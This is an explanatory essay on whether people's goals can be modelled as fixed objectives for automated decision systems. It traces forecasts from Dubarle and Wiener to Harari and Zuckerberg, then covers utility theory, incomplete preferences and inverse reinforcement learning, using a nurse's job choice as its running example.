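# Can human objectives be modelled as fixed goals that automated systems satisfy?

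## The assumption and the forecasts built on it

Since the late 1940s, writers have forecast that computers would one day run societies or people's daily lives. The early forecasts were about computers in government ministries, while recent ones are about personal devices such as phones and glasses. Nearly all of them need some account of what people want, because a system that decides for someone needs something to aim for. The usual account, called the fixed-goal model here, is that people have knowable, stable objectives that a system can satisfy. The systems are automated decision systems, meaning computer systems that choose or recommend actions affecting people, from a 1950s planning program to a personal AI agent that answers its owner's mail.

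Stating the model exactly requires four terms. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function is a rule meant to describe a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A theorem gives the conditions preferences must meet for such a rule to exist. A reward function is the numerical objective that engineers train a learning system to maximise, and it is not guaranteed to match the person's utility function. A signal is a measurable event, such as a click, a price or a rating, that a system takes as input.

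### Five claims in one model

The model bundles together several claims, and a forecast can lean on some of them without the rest:

1. A person's goals are known or knowable. The person can state them, or somebody else can find them out.
2. The goals are stable for as long as the system acts on them.
3. The goals are satisfiable: some state of the world would count as having met them.
4. The goals are readable from signals, so the system need not depend on what the person says.
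5. The goals of different people can be combined into one objective.

Suppose a nurse has two job offers and leaves the choice to a personal agent. A city hospital pays 8,000 dollars a year more, after tax, than a clinic near her home. The clinic saves her 40 minutes of travel each way, or about 293 hours over 220 working days a year. The hospital's higher salary therefore works out to about 27 dollars for each extra hour of travel. If the agent knows that she values an hour of her free time at 36 dollars, it can choose the clinic. When her objectives are knowable in this way, the agent can combine money and free time, which have no common measure, into a single total.

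The job will last for years, but the agent does its calculation on a single afternoon. Assuming stability lets it apply today's value of 36 dollars an hour to the whole contract. If she takes on a mortgage next spring and an hour is then worth 20 dollars to her, the hospital will have been the better choice.

If the goal can be satisfied, the agent can mark the task as done and stop reading job advertisements once she signs a contract. It might also stop at the first offer that is good enough, a rule economists call satisficing. But if she wants work that stays interesting, signing a contract does little to show that she has found it.

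If goals can be read from signals, the agent can work out the 36 dollars an hour without asking her. It finds in her receipts that she regularly pays 12 dollars more for a taxi that saves her 20 minutes over the bus, and it multiplies by three. But she may take the taxi because she dislikes the bus stop after dark, in which case the figure measures something other than the value of her time.

The example so far has included only the nurse's goals. Her husband may prefer the hospital's salary, and the company that runs the agent may have forty other clients who want the clinic's single vacancy. To choose for all of them at once, a system needs a way to weigh one person's goals against another's, and data about the nurse alone can't provide it.

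In practice, one of these claims can be true of a person when another is false. Someone can know exactly what she wants this week and want something else next week. Someone else can want the same thing all his life, such as to be a good father, without ever being finished. An argument against one claim therefore does not refute the others.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with an interest in logic, made one of the earliest forecasts and hoped it would not come true. On 28 December 1948, less than ten weeks after Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out, he reviewed it in *Le Monde* under the heading "Vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine). Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the review in French. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that there was then hardly a computer worthy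 of the name anywhere in the world, and certainly none in France.

Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on, for example, production and the market. It would then use the average psychology of human beings ("la psychologie moyenne des hommes") and the measures that one could take at a given moment to predict how the situation would probably develop. He extended the idea to an apparatus covering every political decision of a state, or of a single world government. He argued that human affairs allow only probable values, so the machine must work with probabilities. Anti-aircraft predictors already did that, so prediction was possible in theory. Chess-playing machines, which he thought feasible, showed that a machine could also find a favourable decision, at least within limits. Government resembled the games that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, but with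 many players and incomplete rules. The state would become the shrewdest player in every game. It could make any other player choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and it would never need to use force.

Dubarle's version of the fixed-goal model rests on fewer assumptions than the versions later forecasters use. He assumes that human reactions can be inferred from statistics, but he doesn't need to know any individual's goals, because an average is enough. He says little about whether the plan gives people what they want.

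He did not accept that the human game is stable. Its rules, he wrote, are themselves functions of time, and they shift partly because the players react to each result. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions could keep such a game stable. Either most players remain sufficiently unaware of what is happening, while informed players exploit them and perhaps keep them unaware, or people show enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a few privileged leaders. A government would therefore have to create the stability that the model assumes people already have. The result might be a "bonheur statistique des masses", a statistical happiness of the masses, that requires deliberate injustice.

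Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took Dubarle's forecast seriously enough to quote it at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950). He replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger, he argued, was that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He thought the machine's great weakness was that it could not yet allow for "the vast range of probability that characterizes the human situation". It could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences among individuals had disappeared. This point responds in particular to Dubarle's average psychology, because an average is a safe guide to individuals only when they do not differ.

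Wiener also thought that his contemporaries had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the capacity to settle "what our purposes are to be". His example is an American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. After a week or two, it was clear that the engineer was fascinated by the mechanism and hardly interested in the music. A system that inferred his interests from the purchase would presumably have offered him piano rolls. Yet a page earlier Wiener writes that scientists must know what man's "built-in purposes" are, so he does not reject the idea of fixed human purposes outright. He does not explain how built-in purposes, which we discover, fit with the purposes we settle by know-what, which we partly make ourselves.

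Wiener's best-known warning is about machines that take instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded" in the same way. A machine that can learn resembles the genie in the bottle, which is not obliged to decide as its owner would have.

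Ten years later, Wiener (1960) gave a more exact version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He describes a learning machine that prepares for nuclear war by playing war games, since it cannot practise in a real one. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wishes, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In his civilian example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, learns six months too late that he should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles. In 1950 Wiener had tied literal-mindedness to machines that do not learn, but the war-game machine learns and still applies its rules literally, because learning improves its strategy without changing its scoring rule. He therefore advises making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which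 we really desire". In present terms, he is warning about the gap between a reward function and a person's goals. The warning is compatible with people having definite goals, since it concerns the difficulty of writing them down for a machine and the risk that mistakes may surface late.

### Michael's cybernation

In the United States, the social scientist Donald Michael (1962) wrote *Cybernation* for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. He used the title word for automation and computers together and looked about twenty years ahead. A footnote near the start lists five assumptions. The last, which is seldom stated so openly, is that there will be "no major shifts in underlying social attitudes and in public and private goals".

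The body of the report gives reasons to doubt it. Michael observed that computers handle people best in the mass, as traffic, financial transactions or consumer demand. He expected this convenience to tempt planners into "inventing a society with goals that can be dealt with in the mass". He already saw something like it in civil defence, where planning for survival after a nuclear attack concentrated on what computers could study and neglected the psychological and social side. He suggested that the whole trend could be seen as an effort to remove the variability in people's behaviour at work and their needs outside it. On this account, planners choose goals that the system can process and people's lives are rearranged to fit, rather than the system learning people's goals and serving them.

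In the closing pages, Michael more or less abandons the footnote's assumption. He asks what people with short working hours will believe in and aspire to, and concludes that a workable cybernated society would have to "generate beliefs, behavior, and goals far different from those which we have held". This isn't quite a contradiction, since a forecaster may hold goals constant to isolate the effect of the machines, and then say what would have to change for the outcome to be bearable. But the twenty-year forecast rests on a premise that Michael himself expected the machines to undermine.

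Dubarle's governing machine dealt with averages, but later anxiety about administrative files concerned profiles of named individuals. In a 1980 *Le Monde* article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's, Lucien Kalfon reported that the average French person appeared in two hundred files. He wrote that each administration sees one aspect of an individual and deals with an abstraction. Linking the files would produce an ideal image of each person, and that person might come under pressure to identify with it.

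### Harari's Google and Zuckerberg's agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari described an extreme version of the profile in a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017). Under a worldview he calls dataism, enough data and computing power would yield "an algorithm that knows you better than you know yourself". In his example, Amazon starts by recommending books based on a reader's past likes and dislikes. Its Kindle then records which pages the reader goes through slowly and where they give up. With face recognition, Amazon can also detect when the reader laughs or gets bored. Finally, sensors on or in the body, which he put five to ten years off, would show Amazon how each sentence affected the reader's blood pressure. After that, he said, Amazon can recommend what to study and whom to date.

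*Yuval Harari Drinks the Kool Aid*, a critical essay on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, quotes the scene, which appears in full in the Harari book that gave the talk its title. A user tells Google about two suitors, John and Paul, whom the user likes in different ways and cannot choose between. Google has read the user's emails, recorded their calls and graphed their heart rate second by second on every date. It recommends John, giving an 87 percent probability that the user will be "more satisfied with him in the long run".

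The scene relies heavily on the assumption that emotions can be read from bodily signals. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari argues that emotions are ultimately biochemical, so an outside system could monitor them in ways that neither the person feeling them nor a therapist can. The blog essay counters, citing the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, that no bodily state corresponds reliably to a given emotion, even within one person. If that is right, Google can learn much less from the heart-rate graphs than Harari supposes.

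Harari drops the idea that people know their own goals, since the algorithm's advantage depends on their not knowing them. He also doesn't need a unified person behind the data. A review in Inference quotes his view that human beings are an assemblage of algorithms "lacking a single inner voice or a single self". This makes the 87 percent harder to interpret. The user came with no ranking of John and Paul, and Google ranks them by a different quantity, expected satisfaction. Someone then has to decide that long-run satisfaction is the right measure, and whose satisfaction to count. Google's advice does not take John's satisfaction into account, although he would be part of the marriage too.

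It is unclear how far Harari believes in the scene. A *Publishers Weekly* review on Apple Books says that he claims to offer "possibilities rather than prophecies", and in the talk he calls some of these recommendations frightening.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a similar assumption in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on 30 July 2025. The letter promises everyone an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears would give the AI context. The letter therefore assumes that an AI can know people's goals, infer them at least partly from such signals, and help achieve them. It allows for some change, because the AI would also help you "grow to become the person you aspire to be". But it then treats that aspiration as fixed, and Zuckerberg does not discuss what happens when the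 aspiration changes too.

His longer 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, repeats the promise in stronger terms. It describes an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works day and night on its owner's relationships, health, career and finances. It also contains two concessions that someone who held a simple fixed-goal model would not make.

Zuckerberg argues against combining everyone's goals in a single system. He writes that there is "no single objective answer to how people define the best life" and that no technology can align with everyone's opposing values at once. Any single superintelligence would have to rank some people's values above others', so he would give each person a separate one. This is a real argument against pooling different people's goals, but it doesn't address conflicts within one person's values. The nurse with two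 job offers has values that pull against each other, and an agent acting for her alone still has to put some of them first. Zuckerberg's plan would also still combine different people's goals in one respect. For those who pay to use more computing power, he proposes an auction that would direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". The auction would weigh people's goals by what they will pay, so a rich person could outbid a poor person who needs the capacity more.

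He also concedes that people have "an infinite demand for new experiences", which he expects to keep them in work. If so, each goal may be satisfiable, but an agent would never reach the last one, and the person as a whole would never be satisfied. A forecast of general contentment would therefore need further argument.

Reactions to the essay were mostly about Meta. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reported the worry that an agent this intimate would, by design, collect data and create dependency. Wiener's point about the purpose put into the machine applies here, because that purpose could be a company's revenue.

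*Reading "All About" Computerization* (Kling, 1994) partly explains why an alarmed friar and an enthusiastic executive can work from overlapping assumptions about people. Kling argues that utopian and anti-utopian writing about computers follows genre conventions that keep certain subjects out of view. Utopian authors in particular describe how a technology would work under ideal conditions. One of his examples is a magazine review of meeting-scheduling software, which praises what the programs can do when everybody keeps a personal calendar up to date but never explains why everybody would. In these forecasts, the ideal condition is a person with settled, legible goals. Kling's criticism fits Zuckerberg, and Harari's matchmaking scene, better than it fits Dubarle or Michael, who both asked what would have to happen to people for the machine to work.

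### Description or approximation

The fixed-goal model can be taken literally or as an approximation, and much of the disagreement over it comes from confusing the two. On the literal reading, people have fixed objectives much as they have a blood group, and a system that gets those objectives wrong needs more data. On the other reading, people may not have fixed objectives at all, but treating them as if they did gives good enough results for a particular task over a particular period.

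A route planner, for example, treats the driver as someone who wants to arrive as early as possible. No driver wants only that, and some take the coast road on a whim. The planner is still useful because the journey is short, a mistake wastes only minutes, the driver can notice it and turn off, and the advice hardly changes what the driver wants from life. Dubarle's anti-aircraft predictor works for similar reasons. The gunner knows the type of aircraft, its recent course, and that the pilot is aware of the shooting. For the few seconds that matter, it is fairly safe to assume that the pilot wants to avoid being hit.

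So if people do change their minds, that refutes the literal reading but doesn't count against the route planner. A critic of the approximation has to show that its error is large for the task in hand, or that the error appears too late to correct, as with the bottles. Conversely, a recommender's success at picking films is very weak evidence that people carry a ranking of possible lives.

The forecasts tend to slide from one reading to the other. In a single sentence, Harari's imagined Google goes from advising on films to holidays, a course of study, and then "which job offer to accept, and even whom to date and marry", as though these decisions differed only in scale. In Zuckerberg's example, his daughter loves to bake, so his agent plans recipes for the weekend and orders the ingredients. Treating her love of baking as fixed is a fine approximation, because if she loses interest, the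 family is only left with some spare flour. But the same agent is also meant to improve its owner's relationships and career, where mistakes take longer to notice and are harder to undo. Dubarle went from gunnery and chess to the government of the planet, although he at least said which condition failed along the way. Michael's footnote is explicitly an approximation, and the only doubt is whether twenty years is short enough for it to hold.

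How much an error in the 36-dollar figure matters depends on how the nurse's agent uses it. If the agent uses it to sort a hundred advertisements into a shortlist, it does little harm even when the figure is off by half, since she will read the list herself. If the agent accepts the clinic's offer in her name, the figure has to stay above 27 dollars for as long as the contract runs.

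## Writing a person's goals as a utility function

The nurse's agent combined money and free time by pricing an hour of her time at 36 dollars. Most things people care about have no such price. Decision theorists have a more general method. They start with a person's ranking of outcomes and turn it into numbers by asking which gambles the person prefers.

### From a ranking to numbers

Suppose the nurse currently works night shifts for an agency. She ranks the clinic above the hospital, and the hospital above staying where she is. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. When the numbers represent only the order, they are called an ordinal utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a finite list of options has an ordinal utility function exactly when the person can rank every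 pair, allowing ties, and the rankings are consistent, with no loops.

Ordinal numbers, which only rank outcomes, are no help with risky choices. The encyclopedia entry compares two gambles, each with even odds. The first has outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's. Comparing these averages is meaningless unless the numbers also represent the size of the gaps between outcomes.

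In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to determine the size of the gaps between utilities, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed in 1926. The nurse's best outcome, the clinic, gets a utility of 1, and her worst, the agency, gets 0. She then chooses between the hospital for certain and a lottery that gives her the clinic with probability p and otherwise the agency. She takes the lottery if p is 0.95 and the hospital if p is 0.3, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the hospital gets a utility of 0.7, because the lottery's average, or expected, utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

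Her agent can now make a choice that the ranking alone could not settle. Suppose the hospital wants an answer by Friday, the clinic has not decided yet, and she will stay at the agency if she turns down the hospital and the clinic then rejects her. If the clinic's chance of hiring her is 60%, waiting has an expected utility of 0.6, which is below the hospital's 0.7, so the agent should accept the hospital. At 80% it should wait. On a scale from 1 to 5, the hospital would score 3.8 and waiting at 60% would score 3.4, so the advice would be the same. Mathematicians call such a function unique up to positive linear transformation, which means u can be replaced by a·u + b as long as a is positive.

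The 60% is the agent's estimate, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory covers the more usual case, in which the probabilities aren't known, by deriving both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

### The four axioms

The method presumes a good deal about the nurse's answers. Write A ≽ B for "she finds A at least as good as B", A ≻ B for "she prefers A to B" and A ∼ B for "she is indifferent between them". Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are then:

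1. Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. She can rank every pair, if only as a tie.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
4. Independence: if A ≽ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p. Mixing the same third outcome into both options, in the same proportion, does not reverse her ranking.

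Their theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. A person's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she ranks all lotteries by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of p × u(outcome) over its possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome.

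The proof closely follows the procedure with the nurse. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has an equivalent lottery between the best outcome and the worst. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a bigger lottery with its equivalent without changing how she ranks the whole. Multiplying out the probabilities then reduces any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. For example, a coin toss between the clinic and the hospital becomes an 85% chance of the clinic (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85). This chance is also the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a bigger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so she ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

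Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. This can look absurd at first, since few people would say they would take that risk at any odds. But in the encyclopedia entry's example, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny risk of death.

The French economist Maurice Allais found a better-known problem with independence in the early 1950s. Suppose people choose between two options in a draw from 100 tickets. The safe option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket, while the risky option pays 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people choose the safe option. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 2,400 dollars on 34 tickets and 2,500 dollars on 33, and many of the same people switch to the 2,500.

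No utility function fits both answers. Choosing the sure 2,400 dollars in the original choice requires 0.34 × u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and taking the chance at 2,500 dollars in the altered choice requires the opposite. Yet the people who answer this way don't seem confused. They can explain that walking away with nothing is worse when they could have had 2,400 dollars for sure.

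### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are consistent in these four ways. Whether anybody's preferences are consistent is a question for psychology, and the choices in Allais's problem suggest that many people's are not. The evidence against transitivity is weaker than it once seemed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports that experiments said to show intransitive preferences often mixed up a person's preferences at different times. Such differences may only show that the person changed their mind, which is not inconsistent.

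The theorem concerns preferences at a single moment. A perfectly consistent nurse could have one utility function this spring and a different one next spring, so a forecaster can't use the theorem as evidence that goals are stable.

It also does not show that the numbers exist in her head. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that when Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli introduced the concept of utility, it could be thought of as a person's overall level of well-being. In the modern theory it is only a summary of preferences. The hospital gets 0.7 because the nurse is indifferent between it and the lottery, and she may never have compared the two before someone asked.

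The theorem also does not establish whether maximising a person's utility function would be good for them. A gambler may consistently rank another night at the casino above a night's sleep. His utility function will then give the casino the higher number, and a system that maximises it will arrange the casino visit even if sleep would be better for him.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for the transitivity axiom is that people whose preferences violate it can be exploited. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A dean offers a candidate a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. She would rather be an assistant professor at 6,000, since it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 to that, since it is more prestigious for slightly less money. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges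 her 20 dollars for each swap. After three swaps, she has the contract she started with and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid being exploited. She sees that if she accepts the associate professorship, she will go on to pay for the full one, so the second swap would lead back to her original contract minus the bribes. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she pays for the first swap and stops. She has not paid for anything she could have kept for free.

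Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence of offers, which exploits even a candidate with foresight. The dean first offers to close the deal on the full professorship for 20 dollars. If she refuses, he offers the associate professorship for nothing. If she refuses that too, he offers the assistant professorship, and if she refuses a third time she keeps the full professorship without paying. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. The first offer is then a choice between paying 20 dollars for the full professorship and ending up as an associate professor. She pays, although three refusals would have got her the same contract for free.

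She might avoid this by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer. Gustafsson rejects this solution, arguing that she should base each choice only on the options still open to her. At the last offer she still prefers the assistant professorship, whatever she resolved earlier. Someone who thinks it can be rational to keep to a plan for its own sake will find the argument less convincing.

The argument also assumes that her preferences stay constant throughout the offers, so it is no objection to people who change their minds. It rules out cycles of preference, but transitivity also covers ties. Gustafsson's further argument for full transitivity depends on the premise that preferences are complete.

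### Why completeness is harder to defend

Suppose someone is torn between careers in accounting and skydiving, an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The person neither prefers one career nor regards the two as equally good. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

Someone could try to pump money out of her too. She has an accounting offer at 60,000 dollars a year, swaps it for the skydiving job, and then swaps that for an accounting job at 59,500 dollars. She considers neither new job worse than the one she gives up, and she ends up in the same career for 500 dollars a year less. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap. She may stop at skydiving, and then the exploiter gains nothing and she is no worse off in her own view.

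Gustafsson concedes that this scheme does not force her to make the swaps, and he defends completeness with additional principles. He argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational, provided her preferences and beliefs are not at fault. The second swap can't be irrational, because she gave up nothing that she preferred to what she got. The first swap must therefore be irrational, whether or not she goes on to make the second.

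Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, side with two critics of this argument, Thornley and Petersen, who argue that a person with gaps in her preferences can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has passed up accounting at 60,000 dollars, she refuses it at 59,500. Gustafsson holds that the 60,000 is by then a sunk cost and shouldn't matter. Whoever is right about ideal rationality, the rule looks easy to follow in practice, especially for an automated agent that can keep a list of what it has refused. So the threat of exploitation gives people, and the designers of their agents, little reason to fill the gaps.

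Many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. According to the encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality, completeness is "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", and Robert Aumann led work on theories without it as early as 1962. A common weaker requirement is that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradicting herself.

Defining preference as whatever a person chooses makes her preferences complete, because she must end up choosing one option from any pair. But if she chooses skydiving over accounting by tossing a coin, she counts as preferring skydiving. An agent that relied on this definition would turn down accounting jobs on her behalf because of the coin toss.

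### Torn between two careers

The small-improvement argument tests whether the torn person regards the two careers as equally good and merely describes her state badly. If she does, raising the accounting salary by 500 dollars a year should make her prefer accounting. But people who are really torn usually stay torn after such a raise. So they did not regard accounting as better than skydiving, worse, or equally good.

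Chang's *Hard Choices* traces a version of the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Joseph Raz used it in 1986 to conclude that some options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. Chang argues instead, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not exhaust the ways two things can compare. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would wrongly call two equally good options incomparable, and she thinks people who recognise only three relations make a similar mistake. She adds a fourth relation, parity, which holds when two options are comparable and differ in value but neither is better.

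She uses what she calls the chaining argument to show that such options are comparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. Now imagine that the sculptor improves by tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one tiny step could make the pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument for parity works only because "is comparable with" is vague. The reasoning resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing all of them does. If Elson is right, the case for parity over plain incomparability is much weaker, but his objection does not affect the small-improvement argument.

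The argument faces two other replies. One is that the person is just ignorant. One of the careers is better for her, or they are exactly equal, and she can't tell which. An extra 500 dollars wouldn't resolve that doubt, so she would still be torn. Chang answers with choices where the person is her own authority. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still finds neither tastier than the other. She isn't missing any fact about how they taste to her. Chang makes the same point about choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

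For desserts this seems right. Careers are a harder case, because most of what matters about a career lies in the future and the person choosing doesn't know it. Chang accepts that people facing such choices are usually ignorant of something, but denies that their ignorance explains why the choice is hard. She argues that someone can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither career is better, and she extends the lesson of the simple cases to the complicated ones. That extension is plausible but unproven, and ignorance may well be most of what makes the choice hard for a young person who has never met an accountant or jumped out of a plane.

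The other reply is that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it may have borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that accounting is the better career. Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule this out. She objects separately that if a case were merely borderline, the person could reasonably settle it any way she liked, and the choice would no longer be hard. This objection does not seem decisive, because people can agonise over how to settle a borderline case when their whole working life depends on it.

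An automated decision system should respond differently to each of these explanations. If the problem is ignorance, the person has a utility function that she can't yet report, and the system should help her find out more, perhaps by arranging a week in an accounting office. If the problem is vagueness, there are many equally good ways of making her preferences precise, and a system that picks one adds something that wasn't in her preferences. If the careers are on a par or incomparable, no utility function fits, however much data the system collects. Giving the careers equal utilities would imply that the 500-dollar rise settles the matter, and giving them unequal utilities would imply that she already had a preference.

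Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as showing that people have incomplete preferences. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates what a person prefers.

### Behaving as if

Economists' standard defence against most of these complaints is that people don't need to have numbers in their heads or calculate anything, as long as they behave as if they were maximising a utility function. This fits the theory of revealed preference, associated with Paul Samuelson, which moved economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose. An economist who wants to predict how many nurses will quit after a pay cut needs a pattern in their choices, and a utility function describes that pattern compactly. If the predictions are good, it doesn't matter that nurses don't think in expected utilities.

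This is a strong argument for using expected utility to predict choices. But the predictions have to match what people do, and Allais's choosers don't even behave as if they maximised expected utility. A model can still be useful for most choices when it is wrong about some. Philosophers and decision theorists mostly treat preferences as judgments that explain choices, though the decision-theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent defences of revealed preference within empirical economics.

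The defence is much weaker when a system has to act for someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. Their example is a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function values an apple more than an orange. Another assigns 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to any other sequence. Both fit the purchases equally well, but only the first would help a system shop for this person tomorrow. Which one to use can't be told from the purchases alone.

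Their deeper objection is that a utility function represents what a person prefers but not why. The nurse may take a taxi to save time or to avoid the dark bus stop, and either reason predicts the same choice while her only options are that taxi and that bus. When a slow tram line opens with a well-lit stop, she might switch to it if she was avoiding the dark stop, but not if she was saving time, so the agent needs to know her reason to serve her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that models only the preferences will generalise badly to new options.

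Engineers lose more detail when they turn a utility function into a reward function for a learning system. The usual reward function scores each step and adds up the scores. Such a sum can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because whether today's action keeps a promise depends on what the person said last month. Engineers can add a record of the promise to the system's description of the current situation, but they have to think of it beforehand.

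Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who would rather align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, accept numerical rewards for some tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually say how much they would pay for quality or how much time they would give up for comfort, so a single score is good enough. They worry about systems with a wider remit. If a person has not yet formed a preference between two careers, a system built to rank everything will rank them anyway, and it may then steer her towards the one it ranked higher.

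## Inferring goals from behaviour and ratings

Getting the nurse's utilities from lotteries requires asking her a lot of odd questions. Her agent avoided this by inferring from her taxi receipts that she values her time at 36 dollars an hour. Economists and computer scientists have general methods for this kind of inference. They take a record of someone's choices, assume a rule connecting what people want with what they do, and work backwards to a reward function that would explain the record.

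Computer scientists call inferring goals from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function that explains observed behaviour. Economists independently developed a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields use similar mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing partly because people can often do things they can't specify. Rawat and Rust quote the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg, where it is unclear what the reward formula should be but many people can demonstrate the task.

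### The Boltzmann rule

The same person may choose sweets on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, so most methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual version is the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). β (beta) measures how closely the person's choices follow the rewards. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is high, they nearly always choose the best option. When β is negative, they favour worse options.

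Suppose a canteen app records that a user picks sweets over fruit 73% of the time. With two options, the rule reduces to

β × (reward of sweets − reward of fruit) = ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is 1, sweets are worth about 1 more than fruit to this user. If β is 2, the gap is only about 0.5, but the user acts on it more consistently. If β is −1, the gap is about −1, so the user prefers fruit but usually picks sweets. All three combinations fit the record equally well, and data from ten thousand more lunches wouldn't distinguish them, because each predicts that the user will pick sweets 73% of the time.

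Confusing the first two versions does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a system that assumes the wrong positive β still ranks all courses of action correctly. The guarantee does not cover a negative β, and an app that got the sign wrong would stock the wrong food. It also requires one β for everything the person does, which rules out someone who is careful about jobs and careless about lunch.

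Economists often interpret the remaining 27% differently. In their models, the person may choose the best option every time but know things that the observer doesn't. For example, the user might have had toothache on the days they chose fruit. Both interpretations use the same formula, so the record fits both. But an app that treats the fruit choices as mistakes would serve sweets every day, while an app that allows for unseen reasons would keep offering both foods.

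### Many goals behind the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since any behaviour is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same. It also includes rescaled copies of each of its reward functions, but these are harmless because the scale of a reward function, like that of a utility function, is arbitrary.

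Other rewards in the set imply different behaviour once circumstances change, as the two explanations of the nurse's taxi rides did when the tram line opened. If people always acted optimally, a system could settle such cases by watching them in enough different circumstances. Some methods instead look for the behaviour that does best on average across the candidate rewards. The average depends on how much weight each candidate gets, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) argues that the most popular weighting is biased.

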